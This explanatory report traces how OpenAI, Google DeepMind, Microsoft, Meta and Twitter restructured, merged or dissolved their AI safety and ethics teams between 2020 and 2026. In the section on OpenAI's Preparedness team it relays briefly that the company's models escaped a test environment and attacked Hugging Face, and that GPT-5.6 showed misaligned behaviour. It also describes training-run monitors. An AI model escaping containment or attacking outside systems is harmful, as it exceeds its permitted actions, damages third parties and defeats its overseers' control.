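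By the end of 2025 OpenAI again wanted a single head of preparedness. It offered $555,000 a year plus equity, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Altman warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the new head would lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. Altman's advertisement mentioned users' mental health as well as cybersecurity. Gizmodo reported that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, so by then she had left or was about to leave.

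Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to fill the post in February 2026 and no longer held it by August. None of the three heads stayed a full year, and the team had no publicly named head for roughly ten of the 32 months after OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023.

Short tenures do some damage even when every head of a safety team is good. A new head has to learn which tests the team trusts, which results were borderline and what the company promised to do about them. Much of that will be written down, but people tend to record decisions more fully than the doubts behind them. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI limited this loss of knowledge in 2025 by leaving the specialists in place.

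### Safety goes under research

The next change came in March 2026, when Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Intelligibberish is a minor site passing on another outlet's report, but Chen's new role fits what happened in July, when he told staff about the next reorganisation.

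Zeff (2026), who had seen Chen's memo, described that reorganisation in the 10 July Wired article *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

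Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024, when she left to help found another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. His work covered model alignment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* says that Safety Systems also works on safeguards, red teaming and deployment decisions. It adds that the team needs someone to streamline its safety reviews, which must combine the views of research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff.

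Chen gave a similar diagnosis in the memo. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and leaving less time between releases, and that as a result "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. If a company releases two models a year and its safety staff need a month at the end to test each one, testing takes two months of the year. With six releases, it takes six months, and the company must either shorten the tests or delay launches. Doing some of the work during training helps, because the testers then know the model before it is finished and the researchers can fix faults while they are easier to fix. To do that, the testers need to be close to the people doing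 the training.

This is a good argument for early access to models but a weaker one for a shared boss, since a chief executive could order the research teams to give an independent safety group the same access. In the parts of the memo that Zeff quotes, Chen also treats the faster schedule as something the safety teams must adapt to, whereas a head of safety might have replied that the schedule was the problem.

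"Folded into research" is a slightly unfair description, however, because Glaese already ran alignment, which is safety work. The main change was to the reporting line. Until March the head of safety systems apparently reported directly to the chief executive. Chen has been between them since March, and Glaese since July, assuming that Glaese still reports to Chen. Both managers also have to produce better models, so a warning that would delay a model passes through two people whose own work it would delay before it reaches Altman, who spends more of his time on data centres.

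Heidecke's reason for leaving is not public. Had he stayed, he would have reported to Chen through a new manager, and executives do leave over such changes, but Zeff reports no complaint from him. He left in the week that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which by the company's own account showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with its predecessors. But Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, and that companies in a young industry may honestly keep changing their minds about where safety checks belong.

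The reorganisation was not quite finished in July. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, but the two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested.

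| | Financial Times, as other outlets relayed it | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The team | OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| The work | Senior staff in existing teams took over separate areas, such as biological and cyber risk | Research leaders cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement |
| Their manager | Not named | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |
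| Scandinaro | Now works on the implications of self-improving AI | No longer head of preparedness, and nothing else changed, as Engadget understood it |

Both sides agree that Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness, that different senior people are in charge of different dangers, and that the work goes on. Nobody has contradicted OpenAI's statement that these people all report to Jain. The two sides disagree about whether those people still form a team, and whether anything besides the leadership changed in July.

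On the second point, the two accounts cannot both be right. In *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, O'Brien summarised the Financial Times as saying that OpenAI had divided the responsibility among existing teams. After hearing from the company, Engadget wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it understood the only change to be Scandinaro's departure from the post, and apologised for the earlier version of its article. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, according to The Next Web.

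CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single change, because removing a manager without appointing a successor would do little to integrate those areas. He may have been talking about the whole summer's reorganisation, including the merger under Glaese, in which case the quotation reveals little about Preparedness.

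The company's history makes the denial easier to understand. In April 2025, OpenAI said that several teams shared the preparedness work, and nobody took that to mean that the preparedness team was gone. In May 2026, Kolter referred in court to a preparedness team as the group that dealt with the framework. OpenAI may therefore use "the team" to mean the people who carry out the framework, wherever they work in the company. If so, the team could still exist after losing its leader and having its members dispersed, and the statement "we have not disbanded the team" gives outsiders very little assurance.

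"Disbanded" nevertheless overstates the agreed facts, which are that the team lost its leader and kept its specialists. That is a smaller loss than Superalignment's, but it still matters because the dangers overlap. An AI agent that is good at breaking into computers might steal the data it needs for a biological weapon, and a model that can improve itself might cross several thresholds sooner than the separate forecasts suggest. Somebody therefore has to put the specialists' findings together, which under Scandinaro was the job of the head of preparedness. The most junior manager now known to see all the findings is Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

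The Next Web gave the best argument for the new arrangement, which is that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, far from the engineers who could act on them. OpenAI tried both designs within 16 months. It spread the work out in spring 2025, advertised for a single leader that December, and was without one again by August 2026. It has not explained what it learned from the first attempt, so it is hard to tell whether it has deliberately gone back to spreading the work out or just has a vacancy.

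### Who was left by autumn 2026

OpenAI also lost its head of ethics in the same weeks. Chloé Bakalar had taken the post in August 2025 and left within a year, the Financial Times reported. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. If so, her departure left OpenAI with no specialist in the subject unless it hired another, though staff elsewhere in the company still write the rules on how its models should behave.

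Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Four senior people in safety or ethics, Agarwal, Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar, left in about six weeks, and Scandinaro changed jobs. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation of their own.

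Other parts of OpenAI were also losing leaders. The chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all stepped down that summer, as the company prepared to go public, and Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left since January. This wider turnover makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out safety. One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperformers. That may be true of some of the commercial staff, but there is no evidence that it is true of the safety leaders, who probably did not all leave for the same reason.

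Below the leadership, safety staffing looks healthier. Kolter testified in May, before the summer's departures, that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in groups covering guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the written rules for the models' behaviour, and investigations. The company had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to an organisation chart in *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026), so safety staff made up between 4 and 5 per cent of the total. No earlier count uses the same definition, so it is impossible to say whether the share has risen or fallen since 2024. The 200 also include people who work on the safety of current products, which OpenAI once distinguished from preparing for much more capable systems.

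In August, the remaining safety staff gained one power, which is to pause a run. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes new rules under which automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams to worrying behaviour during training or testing. The teams must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a form of release authority, although it applies to single runs and not to the launch of a model. The teams don't need permission to pause a run, so this power doesn't depend on how many managers stand between the safety staff and Altman.

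Scandinaro's subject, recursive self-improvement, is quickly becoming central to the company. It means using AI to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. In mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028.

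## What happened to safety work as Google merged its AI labs?

Google has seldom closed a safety team outright. Between 2021 and 2026 it merged such teams, split them, and moved them among Google Research, the DeepMind laboratory and Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Most of the staff seem to have kept their jobs, but the moves changed how close they were to the people building the models and which executives they answered to.

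### One paper and two dismissals

In 2020 Google's best-known group of this kind was Ethical AI, a small Google Research team led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. It studied harms such as bias in face recognition and language software. That autumn Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. They argued that the models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from unchecked text, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand what they write. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

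Google's researchers need the company's approval to publish. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if she got no answer. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review one day before their deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for confidential material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was normal practice, Google held a paper critical of its technology to a stricter standard than others. In 2020 Google had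 also introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", which required authors to consult legal, policy and public relations staff.

In February 2021, Google put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, in an attempt to stabilise them (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Croak, a vice-president of engineering, now led what *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* calls a new centre of expertise. A day after news of the reorganisation, Google dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

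A single senior executive can argue for a subject more effectively than several scattered managers can. But the Ethical AI team had lost both its leaders, and putting it under Croak did not settle the dispute over who could block a paper.

### The merger leaves responsible AI behind

On 20 April 2023 Google merged Brain, an AI team in Google Research, with DeepMind, the London lab it bought in 2014. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

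When Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its responsible-AI researchers stayed in Google Research. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who became chief executive of the merged laboratory, announced this to staff in *Google DeepMind*. Google Research would also keep subjects such as quantum computing and health, all under James Manyika, who already ran the company's technology and society teams. Pichai and Hassabis presented the merger as a way to build AI "more safely and responsibly", but it put most of the people who would build Gemini in a different organisation from the colleagues who studied its possible harms.

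DeepMind's own safety researchers had an easier time, since they stayed in the same laboratory under the same chief executive, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind also had a history of trying to govern itself. Futurism's *Internal Safeguards*, citing an article in the magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis had set up an ethics board that he and his original team, rather than Google, controlled. IBTimes UK's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics research group* reports that DeepMind later started a research unit on ethics and society, which it expected to grow to 25 people within a year. *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), which explained the merger to staff, mentions neither body. It does announce a Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher who would later run the laboratory.

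The merger's effect on daily work is easy to exaggerate. Researchers from the two laboratories kept working on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people on both sides, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). If the model builders were still working apart after three years under one name, moving a safety team on the organisation chart may not lead it to work much more closely with them.

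Alba and Love noted that even before the merger, Google workers were accusing the company of compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

### Closer to the models, and further away

Google also had a Responsible Innovation team, which checked products before launch. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 to apply the company's AI Principles, public rules Google adopted that year after an outcry over a military contract. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes how the team's specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked directly with product teams. By 2023 the team had about 30 people, according to Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team*. It carried out more than 500 reviews that year, including one of Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini.

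Google had done something like the 2026 transfer before. In 2022 it moved this team into the compliance unit of Global Affairs, citing "more centralized governance". Some members feared that their work would shift towards protecting Google and away from preventing harm to consumers, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

It is hard to tell whether they were right. The team still reviewed hundreds of projects after it moved, including one of Google's most important launches. Google's count doesn't include how many reviews stopped or changed a product, which would be better evidence. In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left the post and Google split the team. About 90 per cent of its members, some 27 people, went to Trust and Safety, another part of Global Affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

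A much larger reshuffle followed in April 2024. The 2023 merger had left some model-building teams in Google Research, and Pichai now moved them to DeepMind to put the work that used the most computing power in one place. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research moved too, which Google said was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". This makes sense, because leaving them behind would have separated them from even more of the company's model builders than the 2023 merger had.

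Pichai added that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing. He did not name them, but the description fits Responsible Innovation. South China Morning Post's *Google consolidates teams with aim to create AI products faster* interpreted the change as an effort to centralise accountability after a Google image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. So in 2024 Google moved some responsibility staff closer to its model builders and kept others, including most of Responsible Innovation, in the division that handles its lobbying.

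Office politics may also have played a part. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes an account in which Hassabis demanded more control after the image-generator affair and got it. If that is right, the Responsible AI teams may have gone to DeepMind partly because his control was expanding more broadly.

### Hassabis steps back

By August 2026 DeepMind was falling behind. Its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was about two months late, and several well-known researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 August, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management and became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai did not appoint another chief executive. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory's operations as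 a senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai.

The announcement partly confirmed what had already happened. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Google had made Kavukcuoglu its chief AI architect in June 2025, with a direct line to Pichai. Five sources told Reuters reporter Kenrick Cai that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year by the time Hassabis stepped back. The change in August gave him formal authority. A Google spokesperson said he would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). Those decisions presumably include what to do when a model is ready for customers but does badly on safety tests.

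Cai wrote that Hassabis had worked against some projects that could have earned Alphabet money, although Hassabis's allies deny that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu is known inside Google for paying more attention to commercial needs. None of Cai's sources accused him of neglecting safety. But he took charge with orders to catch up, and Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work", as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported.

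*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said the lab was losing some of its independence and power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But two people told Cai that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced at a lab-wide meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to the corporate side of Google.

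### Ninety people leave the laboratory

Later that month the Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people to Global Affairs. The transfer was due in early September. The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relayed Woo's article. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

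If this was one of the "nontechnical" teams, the label is strange. A useful test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent requires some knowledge of chemistry and testers who know how to draw out the model's abilities. The label better fits the team's studies of users and any policy work it did.

Blueprint for Free Speech relayed members' fears that they would lose sight of what the Gemini developers were doing, which could make it harder to ask the right research questions. For example, if the developers began training a model to plan laboratory experiments, a tester in the same organisation might hear about it in a meeting that month and start writing a test for the new skill. A tester in another division might first hear about it when the finished model arrived a week before launch, and have tests only for what the previous model could do. Formal access to the model would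 not solve this, because the second tester could run any test but would not have known which one to prepare.

They also worried about their independence. Global Affairs has to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a report that Gemini gives real help with a biological weapon would make that harder. But DeepMind's leaders were under pressure to release Gemini, so the transfer replaced one conflict of interest with another. Which is worse depends on whether safety staff should work apart from the people who build the models.

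Some members were worried enough to ask for transfers to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. A company might have a good reason to refuse, because a team that loses its most mobile specialists just before a move may be unable to do its job afterwards. But the refusal also meant that members who considered closeness to the developers essential to their work could keep that closeness only by changing employers, and several of Google's competitors were hiring.

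Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that many teams across the company worked on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of its models. This addressed coordination, but staff had raised a different concern. In the reply that Blueprint for Free Speech quotes, Google did not say how early the testers would see a new Gemini, whether they would get versions without safeguards, or whether they could still attend the developers' meetings.

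This move kept more intact than the break-up of a team at OpenAI, since all 90 or so people were to go together and keep their tasks. The team certainly loses its reporting line through the laboratory that builds the models, where Kavukcuoglu has the final say. A tester who wants a release delayed now has to persuade an executive outside their own division. At best, the head of Global Affairs takes the objection straight to Pichai, and it gets a hearing it might not have had inside DeepMind. At worst, the objection stops in Global Affairs because the division would rather not have it in writing.

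### Were the two transfers opposites?

Google used the word "closer" to justify both transfers, but in 2024 it meant closer to the models and in 2026 closer to other responsibility staff, which can leave a team further from the models. Set out in order, the moves look less like a single reversal:

| Date | Who | What happened | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible-AI teams, including Ethical AI | Put under Marian Croak | A single centre of expertise |
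| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | To the compliance unit of Global Affairs | "More centralized governance" |
| April 2023 | Responsible-AI researchers | Stayed in Google Research when Brain left | Part of its continuing research |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation, about 27 people | To Trust and Safety, also in Global Affairs | The work would continue in a stronger form |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | To DeepMind | Closer to where models are built |
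| September 2026 | AI responsibility team, about 90 people | From DeepMind to Global Affairs | Closer to other responsibility teams |

The 2026 transfer arguably extended a policy that Google began in 2022. Google moved responsibility staff to Global Affairs in both years, and it kept most of the Responsible Innovation team there when it split the team in January 2024. The April 2024 move to DeepMind was an exception.

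The public evidence doesn't establish that the people Google moved into DeepMind were the same people it later moved out, though some of them may have been. Pichai's 2024 memo gives no names or numbers for the Responsible AI teams. DeepMind had its own staff working on ethics and responsibility long before those teams arrived, and it had more than two years afterwards to hire, lose and rearrange people. The similar names are weak evidence, because "responsible AI" and "AI responsibility" are generic terms in technology companies. Only a list of members from both years, or an account from someone who moved twice, could show how much the groups overlap.

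If the groups are mostly different, Google could defend both moves. Researchers who develop ways to make a model less biased need to work with the people training it, while staff who study chatbot users or apply company policy may gain more from working with colleagues who do the same for other products. This defence is fairly strong for the user studies but much weaker for the tests on weapons, because those depend on early access to new models, the same benefit Google cited when it moved people to DeepMind in 2024.

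A simpler explanation is that Google moved its responsibility teams to whichever part of the company was gaining power. The timing fits, since the teams joined DeepMind when Hassabis was gaining control and left weeks after he gave it up and Google began moving other teams to headquarters. It also fits that Google announced both transfers as parts of much larger reorganisations, meant mainly to build and sell models faster. The stated reasons may still have been sincere, because executives who have already decided to reorganise the company have to put the safety staff somewhere, and they can believe in the advantages of the place they choose.

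### The alignment researchers who stayed

DeepMind's alignment researchers fared better in these years than most of their colleagues. At the time of the merger they worked in a few small teams in London and elsewhere. In early 2024 DeepMind put them into a new organisation called AI Safety and Alignment under Anca Dragan, who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo and kept a part-time post at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisation included a new team for AGI safety and an existing one called Scalable Alignment, according to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*. It also took on more immediate problems, such as stopping models from giving harmful medical advice.

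Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, which works on long-term dangers, grew quickly. Its leaders wrote in August 2024 that it had expanded by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far that year. That is a total increase of about 90 per cent in roughly 20 months, spanning both the merger and the April 2024 reshuffle. They did not give a headcount, so the team may have been small to begin with. Still, it grew in a year when OpenAI lost two teams with a similar purpose, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

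The group's alignment researchers studied problems such as how to supervise systems that people cannot easily check and how to work out what is happening inside a model. Its frontier safety staff ran dangerous-capability evaluations and developed DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Combining the two kinds of work gave Google a practical reason to keep the long-term alignment researchers, because some of their colleagues produced test results the company had promised to collect before releasing models.

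This group probably stayed in DeepMind in September 2026, though that is not confirmed. The people who asked to avoid the transfer wanted to join research teams that were staying, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had described the departing teams as nontechnical. If the group did stay, the move separated two groups that test Gemini for extreme dangers, and someone has to combine their findings across two divisions. OpenAI faces the same problem now that different people look after different risks.

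DeepMind has had internal councils that could help with this. In 2025, its Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by its chief operating officer and head of responsibility, reviewed projects against Google's AI Principles. An AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg dealt with extreme risks from more powerful systems. A council can keep staff connected after a reorganisation separates them, if its members from the other division still see unreleased models and can raise objections with whoever decides. This access and influence matter more after the transfer because the members no longer all work for Hassabis.

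The researchers who stayed have worries too. Staff under some of the leaders who left in August had enjoyed unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects, Cai reported. Computing power was also scarce. Disagreements over chips had already left important areas of Gemini without enough of them, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was urging the company to put resources into AI that improves itself. A long-term safety project that needs thousands of chips would have to compete with both Gemini and self-improving AI. Nothing suggests that Google has cut the alignment group's share, but a team can run short without an announced cut, as Superalignment did.

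Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind for over two years, resigned in June 2026 over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, as Nolan reported. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he fought the deal from inside the company, including at a lunch with Jeff Dean. His departure was therefore not a result of the August reorganisation.

The next complaints became public in November 2026, six years after Gebru asked who had blocked her paper, and again concerned what Google's researchers could say about the dangers of its technology. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could tell the public. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*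 attributes the limits to non-disclosure agreements.

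## How did Microsoft, Meta, Twitter and xAI treat their safety teams?

Between late 2022 and late 2023, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter each closed a responsible-AI team. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, and by February 2026 a former employee was calling safety there "a dead org". Google had mostly moved safety staff between divisions when it merged its laboratories, whereas these four companies more often dispersed or dismissed them. The reasons they gave ranged from heavy losses to a belief that safety doesn't need its own team.

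### Microsoft: thirty people, then seven, then none

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the principles, but product staff often couldn't tell what they meant for their work, a former employee said in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team showed staff how to apply them, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people. In 2020 the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They worked in the group that builds Microsoft's AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, so they were close to the people they advised.

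In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed, in which John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, explained the cut. He told the team that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and said that the team's concern had always been Microsoft's effect on society. Montgomery replied that he probably wouldn't, since the pressures would stay the same. He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving", because more of the work would happen inside product teams and the central group would give up some of its responsibilities.

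Most of the members moved to other jobs at Microsoft, and those who remained found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them in an online meeting that the company was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs.

The timing suggests that Microsoft didn't close the team to save money. The team had already lost about three-quarters of its members in October, but most of them stayed on the payroll, and the layoffs in March could save only seven salaries.

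In its last year, the team tested Microsoft's Bing Image Creator before launch. The tool uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. In a memo, the team warned that this could harm artists and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work.

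Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the same month it cut the team. Employees told Platformer that the company had adopted neither suggestion, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. It may have made changes other than the two suggested. The team had early access to the product but no power to hold back its release. Its worry about artists was reasonable. In February 2023, the picture agency Getty Images sued the maker of another image generator for using more than 12 million of its photographs without permission.

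Microsoft defended the closure by saying that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in the Office of Responsible AI and across its product teams. It gave no figures, and it counted people who were "accountable" for its AI principles, which could include engineers who work mostly on other things. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, was unimpressed and wondered whether Microsoft thought a company could focus too much on AI ethics.

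The Office of Responsible AI survived, and the system around it in 2026 is bigger and more formal than the lost team ever was. Microsoft counted almost 2,500 product reviews in the year to June 2026. Split among the team's 30 members in 2020, that would have been about one review per person every three working days. The company's short questionnaire on which requirements apply to a product deals with much of the confusion the former employee described, but it can only point staff to existing rules. It doesn't replace people whose job was to notice harms that no rule covered yet, as the team did with the image tool.

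The president and the chief technology officer (CTO) now head the council that oversees this work. In 2022, according to Montgomery, the CTO was one of the two executives who most wanted the models out quickly. The CTO can make product teams listen in a way the Ethics and Society team could not, but also has a strong interest in launching on time.

### Meta: from teams to questionnaires

Meta has closed two teams of this kind. It broke up its responsible innovation team in 2022, and Zvika Krieger was the company's director of responsible innovation until that year. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team.

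Most of Meta's Responsible AI team moved to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, according to Verdict. The rest went to the division that builds the systems and tools for running AI. Meta said it would keep prioritising and investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the former members would continue to support this work across the company. The Information described the move as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted that Meta had already laid off some of the team's members earlier in the year.

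On paper, Meta embedded safety researchers in its generative AI group. A researcher who joined the group could probably see new models earlier than before, but now worked for a manager whose group existed to ship products. Meta did not publish how much of anyone's time would still go to safety.

Later reorganisations made the staff even harder to trace. In May 2025 Meta split a large AI organisation into smaller teams to develop products faster, without cutting any jobs, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wrote that the new structure would give each group more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". A dependency is anything that one team must wait for another to do, such as a safety review, though Cox may not have had safety reviews in mind.

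In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and made the company's head, Alexandr Wang, its own chief AI officer. That October Wang announced about 600 layoffs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the new AI division. The layoffs affected AI infrastructure, product roles and a long-established research laboratory, but spared the unit with many of Meta's expensive recent hires, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division*. Meta's Responsible AI staff had moved to product and infrastructure in 2023, and the layoffs may or may not have included any of them. Because they no longer formed a team that reporters could ask about, a company-wide layoff could remove them without anyone outside noticing.

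Under Meta's old system, human assessors had to approve an update to Facebook or Instagram before its release. They considered whether it might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false and violent material. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project, and in most cases an AI system immediately returns a decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants help, but it is largely up to the team to ask. The assessors who used to check launches had a form of release authority, and Meta gave most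 of it to the product teams.

Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human experts for new and complex issues, and auditing the system's decisions. But the documents that Allyn and Bond saw showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta's European headquarters would keep control of decisions about users in the European Union, where the law is stricter.

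Krieger's main objection was that Meta judges product managers, who are not privacy experts, partly on how quickly they launch, so they have little reason to look hard for a problem that would slow them down. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, because people can only review so much, but that people should still check the systems.

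Both are partly right. Microsoft also uses a questionnaire, but mainly to determine which rules apply, and it still sends its most sensitive products to the Office of Responsible AI. At Meta, the answers lead straight to a decision for most changes.

In October 2025, in the same week as the 600 AI layoffs, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number at more than 100. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that with more consistent, automated reviews "we don't need as many roles".

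It is much less clear who handles the safety of Meta's own AI models in 2026. Meta designed its automated reviews for changes to apps, and Wang's division makes the models. Somebody there presumably tests them before release, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the testers form a team, or whom they can persuade to delay a launch.

### Twitter: half the company and almost all of the team

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team studied whether the company's algorithms were fair. Its director, Rumman Chowdhury, had set up a contest that paid outsiders for finding bias in an algorithm. The team was also researching political bias. This work might have helped Twitter avoid unfairly penalising particular viewpoints, and could have been useful to Musk, who often complained about censorship.

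Chowdhury told Wired that Twitter had put the team's work on hold because of the coming sale to Musk, and that "we were told, in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat", as Analytics Insight relayed. A reorganisation can evidently affect a safety team before it happens, if managers start guessing what the next owner will dislike.

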